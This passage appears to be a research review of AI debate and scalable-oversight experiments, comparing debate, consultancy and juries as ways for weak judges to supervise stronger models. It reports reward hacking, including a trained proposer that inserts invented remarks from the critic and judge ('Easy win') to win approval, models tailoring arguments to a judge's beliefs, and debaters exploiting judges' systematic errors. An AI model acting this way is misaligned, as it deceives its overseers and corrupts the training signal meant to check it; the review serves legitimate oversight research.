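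The first published figures for open consultancy were too low because the researchers had mistakenly selected transcripts by the judge's answer instead of the consultant's. They found the mistake thanks to a comment by Roger on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were roughly as accurate as Gemini Pro 1.5 answering alone, as one would expect if they mostly deferred to it.

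As Roger argued, forcing consultants to lie makes consultancy look worse overall, but it also makes judges look better at catching errors. Judges accepted more wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues think this is because consultants are assigned to lie on easy and hard questions alike, whereas their own mistakes are mainly on hard ones. A model's own mistakes, which a supervisor most needs to catch, are therefore harder to detect than experiments with assigned answers suggest.

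Roger proposed a test of whether a consultant trained to convince would keep arguing for what it believes. The consultant earns a reward for being convincing and a small bonus for being wrong. If it still argued for correct answers, that would show that honesty has a real advantage and that the model was not just keeping its earlier habits.

### A critic free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped forced lying. A proposer writes its own solution to a problem, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then make two more speeches, and the judge says whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic. In a simpler baseline, the judge sees only the problem and the solution.

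The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from examples and produce a grid that matches the hidden answer exactly. A June 2026 update added competition mathematics. The judge was always a weaker model from the same family as the debaters.

Because proposers were right more often than wrong, a judge who always agreed could score well on accuracy. The researchers therefore used macro-F1. For each kind of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

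F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For correct solutions, precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge labels correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time and the judge always agrees, the F1 score is 0.756 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is 0.378.

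| Debaters / judge | Full debate | Critic's opening only | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
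| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

The researchers count five pairings in which debate beat consultancy: both pairings on logic, the larger Qwen pairing on mathematics and code, and gpt-oss on mathematics. Debate had a clear lead over showing the judge the solution alone (last column) in only three pairings, by 15 to 19 points, and a smaller lead of 5 points in a fourth. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 with the solution alone, so debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's speeches had lowered the judge's score. Consultancy lowered the score by 7 to 11 points in all three mathematics pairings, although no one had told the consultant to defend a wrong answer.

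Still, these gains are larger than those Kenton and colleagues found for judges who could see everything. In the three pairings where debate helped on logic and code, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, while the share of correct ones it rejected was about the same. A critic can point to an example that the proposed rule doesn't fit, or an input that breaks the program, and the judge can check it.

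### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues asked why debate helped some pairings of debater and judge and not others. A wide gap in ability between the two does not explain their results on code. Debate helped the judge in the larger Qwen pairing, where the debater solved 74% of the programming problems alone and the judge solved 65%. It didn't help in the smaller Qwen pairing, where the gap was wider, at 65% against 52%.

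Debate helped when the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was from the solution alone. In the two code pairings where debate failed, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those pairings also checked much less of the work themselves once a critic had spoken, and they summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony. The critic's lack of advantage and the judge's reduced checking always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis, because the paper has only five pairings and a more capable judge might be better at everything.

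Their later data suggest that even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics make mistakes on hard problems, but the researchers concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. This deference does little harm while the critic gives its honest opinion, but a critic rewarded in training for convincing the judge could exploit it.

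A developer also needs problems with known answers to find out in advance whether the critic is better than the judge. The developer has to assume that the critic's advantage carries over to problems that nobody can check.

Showing the judge only the critic's opening worked about as well as a full debate, which agrees with the earlier results on hidden stories. This doesn't mean that attacking an argument is useless, because the critic reads the solution before it speaks and its opening is already a reply. The researchers had also tried two proposers with competing solutions, but gave up because models judged only on their own answers had no incentive to engage with each other.

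### Is it still debate?

Julian Michael raised two objections in comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*. One was that a guessing judge's F1 score depends on how often they accept solutions. Because consultancy makes judges more agreeable, macro-F1 might favour debate even if judges couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones under either method.

The researchers checked this for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where the judge accepted 79% of solutions in debate and 86% in consultancy. Random verdicts at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, which accounts for about one point of the 14-point difference. They also calculated Youden's J, the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect ones. J equals c − i in the consultancy formula and averages zero for any judge who guesses. It was higher in debate than in consultancy in all five pairings.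 Balanced accuracy, which is ½ + ½J and is the accuracy the judge would have if half the solutions were correct, was between 6 and 14 percentage points higher in debate. The difference from consultancy is therefore real, although this check doesn't address the point about judges who see only the solution.

Michael also objected that a critic who may agree is no longer an adversary, and that the set-up is more like an elaborate grader than a debate. For scalable oversight, he wanted to know what happens when the models work against the judge. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial. They had let the critic choose whether to agree so that they could compare the set-up fairly with open consultancy, and they planned to train models under both kinds of rules. Under their proposed rewards, the models would win or lose points when they disagreed, get nothing when they agreed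 on a correct solution, and both lose points when they agreed on a wrong one.

Michael is right on this point, at least as it applies to the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The models in this experiment were not asked to lie, and their speeches were not selected for persuasiveness. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use an honest second opinion from a model that is better at checking. Debate needs this, but it also needs the second opinion to stay useful when the critic's reward depends on the judge's verdict.

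### How much checking a judge can do

A single adviser may be enough when the judge can run reliable checks. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who questions one model, rejects its claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it only after enough checks pass. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.

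More checks let fewer false claims through, but they can also cause more true claims to be rejected, because people make mistakes when checking. If each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, five checks let through at most about 3% of false claims. If each check exposes one only a tenth of the time, it takes 29 checks to get below 5%. Someone who carries out each check correctly 99% of the time may reject about 5% of true claims after five checks and 25% after 29.

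This kind of partial checking fails against obfuscated arguments. It works only if the argument for a false claim tends to have errors in many places, or if some test can expose the claim as false wherever the error is.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult science and general questions, with a language model in the person's role. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. When the researchers told the other model to defend wrong answers, the verifier rejected most of them. As with assigned consultants, these deliberately wrong answers may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

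### Oversight across a gap in ability

The experiments so far compare particular pairs of models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to describe how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system grows. They treat oversight as a game between the two, in which each player has a general Elo rating and a separate rating for that game. The game rating rises linearly with the general rating, except where a player is too weak to play the game at all or so strong that more ability no longer helps.

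They fitted this model to four games, one of which was debate, and used it to study nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. For a total gap of 400 general Elo points, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
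| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by a wide margin, with an overall success rate of 51.7%. In an ordinary Elo contest, a player 400 points behind would win about 9% of the time, so general ability seems to give the stronger side much less of an advantage in debate than in most contests. But debate would still fail almost half the time, and Engels and colleagues found that success rates fell further for stronger systems. Every step in a chain has to succeed, so two equally difficult steps would each need to work about 72% of the time to give 51.7% overall.

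These figures also depend on the assumption that general ability determines how well a system plays. Training a model specifically to win debates can make it debate better than its general ability would predict. The debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained in 2024 gained about 270 Elo points at debating from a short training run on one kind of task. A developer who placed both systems on Engels and colleagues' curve by general ability could underestimate how persuasive the trained one had become. The curve also does not show whether that extra persuasiveness would help true answers more than false ones.

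## Judges with prior beliefs, 2025 to 2026

Judges in the hidden-text experiments had no opinion about the story before the debate. On many questions, a supervisor will already have an opinion, and it may be wrong. This is a harder test of debate, because a debater defending the incorrect answer can then win by agreeing with the judge.

Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a 20% chance before the debate, or odds of 1 to 4. When GPT-4-Turbo judged debates about hidden stories in 2024, the correct side had an advantage of about 196 Elo points, or odds of 3.1 to 1. If the judge multiplied the two sets of odds, they would give the correct answer only a 44% chance after the debate, compared with 76% for a judge who started with no opinion. Belief bias, the tendency to rate arguments by their conclusions, would lower the 44% further.

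Optimisation pressure could increase it too, because a model could learn what its judge believes and build false arguments on those beliefs.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. If debate makes judges who start out right more likely to stay right, accuracy rises even though nobody has given up a false belief. It therefore matters how often debate corrects judges who start out wrong, and how often it misleads judges who start out right.

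### COVID-19 and climate claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true or false. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. A correct general belief doesn't always settle such a claim. For example, someone who rightly thinks that masks work may still misjudge whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

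Participants first gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and could ask questions. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants. It had reference sources to cite and was not trained for the task.

| Judge accuracy, before → after | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
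| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy among sceptics is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The 15.2 and 4.7 points are differences between debate and consultancy, although the paper's abstract presents them as improvements in accuracy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead was smaller among sceptics because consultancy raised their accuracy and lowered that of mainstream judges.

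Despite their general beliefs, the sceptics also began almost as accurate as everyone else on these particular claims, so comparing the groups provides little evidence about judges who start with a false belief. The sessions in which a judge's first answer was wrong are a better test, and the published figures are detailed enough to work out what happened in them.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
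| Mainstream judges: wrong at first, right at the end | 43% | 42% |
| Mainstream judges: right at first, wrong at the end | 13% | 36% |
| Sceptical judges: wrong at first, right at the end | 46% | 49% |
| Sceptical judges: right at first, wrong at the end | 17% | 25% |

Debate corrected judges' wrong answers about as often as consultancy did. Its advantage was that fewer judges who were already right switched to a wrong answer, which is useful to a supervisor.

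Strongly held mistakes were harder to correct. Debate changed the minds of 61.5% of judges who were wrong and unsure (confidence up to 40 out of 100), but only 33.3% of those who were wrong and at least 70% confident. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the confident group, but the difference from debate is not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

The consultancy sessions also show how much a false argument gains from agreeing with the judge.

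| Judge's final answer matches the consultant's | Consultant correct | Consultant incorrect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed at first | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| Judge disagreed at first | 75% | 51% | 24 points |

An incorrect consultant who told judges what they already believed was almost as successful as a correct one. A ceiling effect explains part of this, but the gap between correct and incorrect consultants was also smaller in log-odds, at 0.70 against 1.05. Some of the rest may be because judges who started with the wrong answer were probably facing harder claims.

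Judges were overconfident under both protocols, though less so in debate. Rahman and colleagues report an average squared error (Brier score, where lower is better) of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that in debate and worse in consultancy.

The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. Since the lead was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, it was presumably about 4 on climate claims.

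### Models that imitate biased judges

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as the judge while playing a persona. Each persona combined one participant's age, education, politics and other details with that person's beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
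| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

The researchers suggest that judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI systems. Strangely, though, the model became more accurate by taking on the beliefs of less accurate people. If the personas had reproduced those people's biases, they should have reproduced their mistakes too.

Giving GPT-4o a persona apparently did not make its verdicts more like those of human judges. On the same debates, the persona judges agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time, while GPT-4o without a persona agreed with them slightly more often, at 67.9%. Given how accurate the persona and human judges were, they would have agreed on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas may have changed how GPT-4o read the debates, perhaps by making it read more carefully, but they are a poor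 substitute for people with real prior beliefs.

Telling the debaters about the persona did not lower accuracy, which is mildly reassuring, but both had the same information and neither had been trained to exploit it.

### What the debaters believe

The 2018 claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments count any argument for the wrong answer as a lie, but a model that has misunderstood the question may believe its own argument. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore measured the debaters' beliefs first.

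The researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer was taken as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't measure judge accuracy or the correct-incorrect gap.

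In some debates, a model read a description of the judge before choosing which side to defend. The researchers wrote each description to conflict with the model's own belief. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution would read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would presumably favour, but they rarely switched without a description. Models therefore already argue for what the judge believes when merely prompted to be persuasive, and training them to win could strengthen this tendency. The experiment doesn't show whether switching helps a model win, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and did not play the described character.

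All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for positions they held. Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the 2018 claim. But in simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which models argued which side. If the debaters and the judge have learned similar values, a model that argues for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's belief too. Agreement with the judge could then explain the higher ratings, even if lying is no harder.

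Another result fits this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one for the position the model held and one for the opposite. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument for the opposite position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to language models. The two results are compatible, because a judge can think an argument is well made and still reject its conclusion. Rewarding well-made arguments in training could therefore favour positions the model does not hold, and rewarding wins could favour positions the judge already holds, in both cases regardless of which position is true.

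### People with false beliefs about technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, returned to questions with known answers. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. They designed the pairs so that a false general belief would lead to the wrong specific answer. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is likely to think that US policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

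The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. In each condition, about half started with the true general belief and the rest with the false one. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Debaters wrote three turns of up to 100 words and had to stay consistent with the general belief behind their statement. Judges had no source text or verified quotations.

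| Human accuracy | Before | After | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

This is the clearest evidence that debate can correct people's false beliefs, but it is limited. The samples were small, with about 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, inferred from the percentages. The final nine-point difference between the protocols has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Debate judges also finished only a little above chance, far below the 88% that human judges reached in 2024 when debaters could quote from a hidden story.

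Some of the 16-point rise may be due to chance in the first answers. The design should have produced a starting accuracy of around 50%, but the debate group started well below that. If some of those judges were guessing, their accuracy would tend to rise towards 50% when they answered again, even without a debate.

Results from people who read a debate before discussing it with others suggest a smaller benefit. Accuracy rose after the debate from 52.0% to 63.0% among those who later discussed it with other people (p = 0.118), and from 50.5% to 54.3% among those who later discussed it with two language models (p = 1.0). Neither increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy rose after debate in every group, so a real benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

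Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. People read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered about the debated statement. The researchers think the benefit transfers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have been guessing.

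People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. In the pooled debate data, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among the 27.6% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence. A developer could use only these judgements as a training signal, but a debater under optimisation pressure would then have a reason to raise judges' confidence as well as persuade them. People who were less confident before the debate seemed to benefit slightly more from it, by four or five points, but the difference was not significant.

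### Model judges gain, lose or stay level

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. In one version, the judges received no instructions about what to believe. In another, a system prompt gave half of them the true general belief and the other half the false one.

| Judge accuracy, before → after debate | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs, half of them false | Only judges assigned the false belief |
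|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | **85% → 90%** | 52% → 53% | 17% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% | 13% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | **50% → 60%** | 4% → 20% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | **54% → 61%** | Improved |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% | Improved |

Bold in the two middle columns marks statistically significant changes. Claude Sonnet 4's six-point loss without an assigned belief was not significant (p = 0.068). Among smaller open models without assigned beliefs, Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a significant loss, and the others had smaller losses that were not significant.

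The judges without assigned beliefs probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little room to improve, while a false case in the debate could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. They present this as tentative because they did not vary the gap directly and people differ from models in other ways.

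With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate had no significant advantage over consultancy either. When the researchers assigned the judge a belief in its prompt, consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% if the belief was true and raised it from 11% to 21% if the belief was false. Debate had the opposite effect, raising accuracy slightly with a true belief and lowering it with a false one, so the judge became more committed to its assigned belief either way. This may be because debate gives the judge an argument for each side, and it can pick the one that fits its belief.

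Assigned beliefs are an imperfect imitation of real ones. The judge's instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been unconvinced by the debate, or may just have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

### Systematic errors and juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's predictable errors. Carro and colleagues describe this argument and its proposed remedy, a jury of judges who do not share the same errors.

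Debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors, such as false beliefs and order effects. Random errors do less damage because they don't consistently favour either side. In the 2025 experiment on debaters' beliefs, the model judge favoured whoever spoke second when that debater could read the other's latest argument before replying. This bias was significant for all but one pairing of models.

The danger is greatest in a recursive debate, where the debaters break a large question into smaller claims and the judge rules on only one of them. Suppose a judge is wrong about one claim in 100 on average, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 200 claims. There is an 87% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 200, so a debater who knew the judge's errors could usually win. If three such judges voted and their errors were unrelated, the debater would need a claim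 that fools at least two of them, and the chance that any of the 200 does so is about 6%.

If all three judges make the same errors, the chance remains 87% no matter how many more judges like them join the jury. The proposal therefore depends on the judges making different errors. Voudouris and colleagues predicted that larger juries would not help when judges share a bias.

The panel experiments by Carro and colleagues agree with that prediction. Some panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with a majority of one assigned either the true or the false belief. Expanding these panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve results. Majority voting in three-judge panels raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% after a debate, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 52.5% to 55.3%, but neither gain was significant.

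Discussion between copies of the same model did not help either. When the researchers required the three judges to agree, discussion significantly lowered accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels where the majority had started with the true belief. When the judges did not have to agree, those in the minority were still about three times as likely to change their answer as those in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%).

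Conformity alone would affect true and false beliefs equally, but the judges with the correct answer gave way more often.

| Minority judges who changed their answer | Started correct, became wrong | Started wrong, became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

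Carro and colleagues say this could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the evidence is weak. After they adjusted for the judges' confidence, the difference among copies of one model was not significant (p = 0.22). They also note that the judges given false beliefs may have followed their prompts more stubbornly. The reversal in varied panels was significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21).

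Variety seems to help discussion. In panels of seven varied judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). These panels combined different models with different demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers did not test voting in varied panels, although that is the closest match to the jury in the example above.

The human panels did best with voting. Majority votes rose from 43.1% accuracy before the debate to 62.5% after it, and confidence-weighted votes from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both). Most of the rise came from the debate. The votes combined the answers of people who had judged debates individually, and those people were right 61.3% of the time, so majority voting added about one percentage point and confidence-weighted voting about four. Discussion with other people or with language models added nothing measurable.

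The debaters in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and in both studies by Carro and colleagues worked from prompts. No one trained them or selected their arguments to convince a judge. They defended statements the researchers gave them, or at most chose a side, so they could not search for claims on which a judge or jury was likely to be wrong, as debaters trained against a weaker judge can learn to do. The tests of panels therefore measured average errors, while the argument for juries concerns the worst errors a dishonest debater can find.

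## Reinforcement learning against a weaker judge, 2026

In 2026, three research groups studied debate as a training method on problems where the judge can see everything. A proposer writes its own solution rather than defending an assigned answer, a critic responds, and the proposer earns a reward when the judge accepts the solution. The main measure is how often the proposer's solutions are correct, because a user will normally see only the solution, not the debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had instead measured how well judges decided between assigned answers.

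### Selection as a rehearsal for training

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N selection to find out cheaply what training might do, without training a model. They chose 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong but sometimes solved. For each question, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In a longer version, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to about 52,500 texts and $500 per question. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single "yes" or "no", and its probability for "yes" was the proposer's score.

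With all these texts stored, the researchers could calculate the effect of selection without generating more. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), best-of-n picks the solution with rank r with probability

(r/50)^n − ((r − 1)/50)^n.

The top solution has a 2% chance for n = 1, 18% for n = 10 and 33% for n = 20. The same formula with the ranking reversed describes a critic that looks for the most damaging critique.

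Without a critic, selection on the programming problems raised the judge's average score but lowered the share of correct solutions, so wrong solutions must have been more common among those the judge scored highest than among the rest. On the grid puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Gould and colleagues do not give separate win rates or log-odds for correct and incorrect solutions, but the change in accuracy shows which kind selection favoured.

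Adding a critic generally raised the proposer's accuracy, and it reduced the damage from judge hacking on the programming problems and proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. To check whether the extra text explained the gains, the researchers let a proposer without a critic think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

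Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. This raises doubts about the 2018 proposal, which relies on an opponent that improves along with the proposer. But even without selection, each solution's score was an average over 50 critiques, which made the critic stronger. In a follow-up comment on the post, one of the researchers reported that averaging had a large effect, while selection added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. A proposer in training might face only one critique of each solution, without the benefit of averaging.

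Selecting critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, where the best critiques contained a numerical counterexample. One problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with N branches of length M. The proposer's formula, NM(NM + N − 1), gave the right answer for the example in the problem statement but was wrong in general. A weak critique included a calculation for two branches of length 1 that gave six steps, matching the formula, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The judge's probability fell to zero with a stronger critique, which gave four steps for the same case and presented this as a refutation of the formula.

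The correct number is five, because it takes one step to reach the end of a branch and an average of four more to reach the other end. The formula therefore fails in this case, but the critique that convinced the judge also miscalculated. Selecting critiques for the damage they do favours those that state a number confidently, and the judge had to answer in one word, which left no room to check the number.

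### Training a proposer and a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human who scores the outputs. The researchers did not train the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

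Each debate had three steps:

1. The proposer reasoned in private, then wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private, and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and decided eight times, independently, whether the final answer was correct.

The proposer's reward was the fraction of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six votes for the proposer earned it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The game is called constant-sum because the two rewards add up to one, apart from penalties for breaking the rules on format and length. Averaging eight votes reduces random variation but does not correct errors that the judge makes every time.

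In the single-player baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In a third version, the researchers ignored the judge and rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer, which gave an approximate upper limit. In the other two, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The researchers needed a measure of the judge that would reveal hacking by either side. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and averages zero for one who guesses. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and TN the wrong ones it rejects. Then

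MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Here are three invented judges who each see 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

| | Careful judge | Judge fooled by the proposer | Judge fooled by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 69 | 21 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 30 | 9 | 27 | 0 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
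| Judge accuracy | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| Gap in win rate | 60 points | 9 points | 30 points |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

For the careful judge, the calculation is (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) = 1,260 / 2,058, or about 0.61.

The third judge gives a proposer more incentive to be right than the second does, even though it is much less accurate. The second accepts almost everything, so a proposer gains little by being right. The third rejects most correct solutions, but being right raises the chance of a reward from zero to 30%.

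The MCC is closely related to the gap in win rate between correct and incorrect solutions. If c and i are the shares of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, p is the share of solutions that are correct, and q is the share that the judge accepts, then

MCC = (c − i) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

A stable MCC therefore suggests that the correct-incorrect gap has survived training, as long as p and q have not changed much.

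### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
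| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers.

The difference in peak accuracy is only two points, and its size is uncertain. The researchers give a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent. They combined three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and a single run with true answers. They also picked the best point of each run, which may slightly favour debate because a run that stays near its peak has more chances of a lucky measurement than one that declines quickly.

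Lasting accuracy matters more than peak accuracy, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also argue. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The transcripts show that the baseline proposer learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, this impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60%, in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

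In one problem, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9 in order to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the letters typed afterwards. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, and answered 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. The proposer then added invented remarks in which the critic finds no flaw and the judge agrees, including the comment "Easy win". The real judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted it.

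The proposer trained with a critic did not learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it had to find the smallest value of a product of two sums. It derived a condition that any solution must meet and assumed that the most extreme value it allowed could occur. The critic pointed out that at that value the proposer's cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three. The judge then correctly rejected the answer. The proposer's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so the mistake was hard to spot from the size of the answer.

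The critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that changed the answer. It often conceded at first, but rarely did late in training. Instead, it pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or complained that the problem was ambiguous, for example about whether the numbers had to be real. A second prompt, which told the critic to argue against every solution, led to the same behaviour, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

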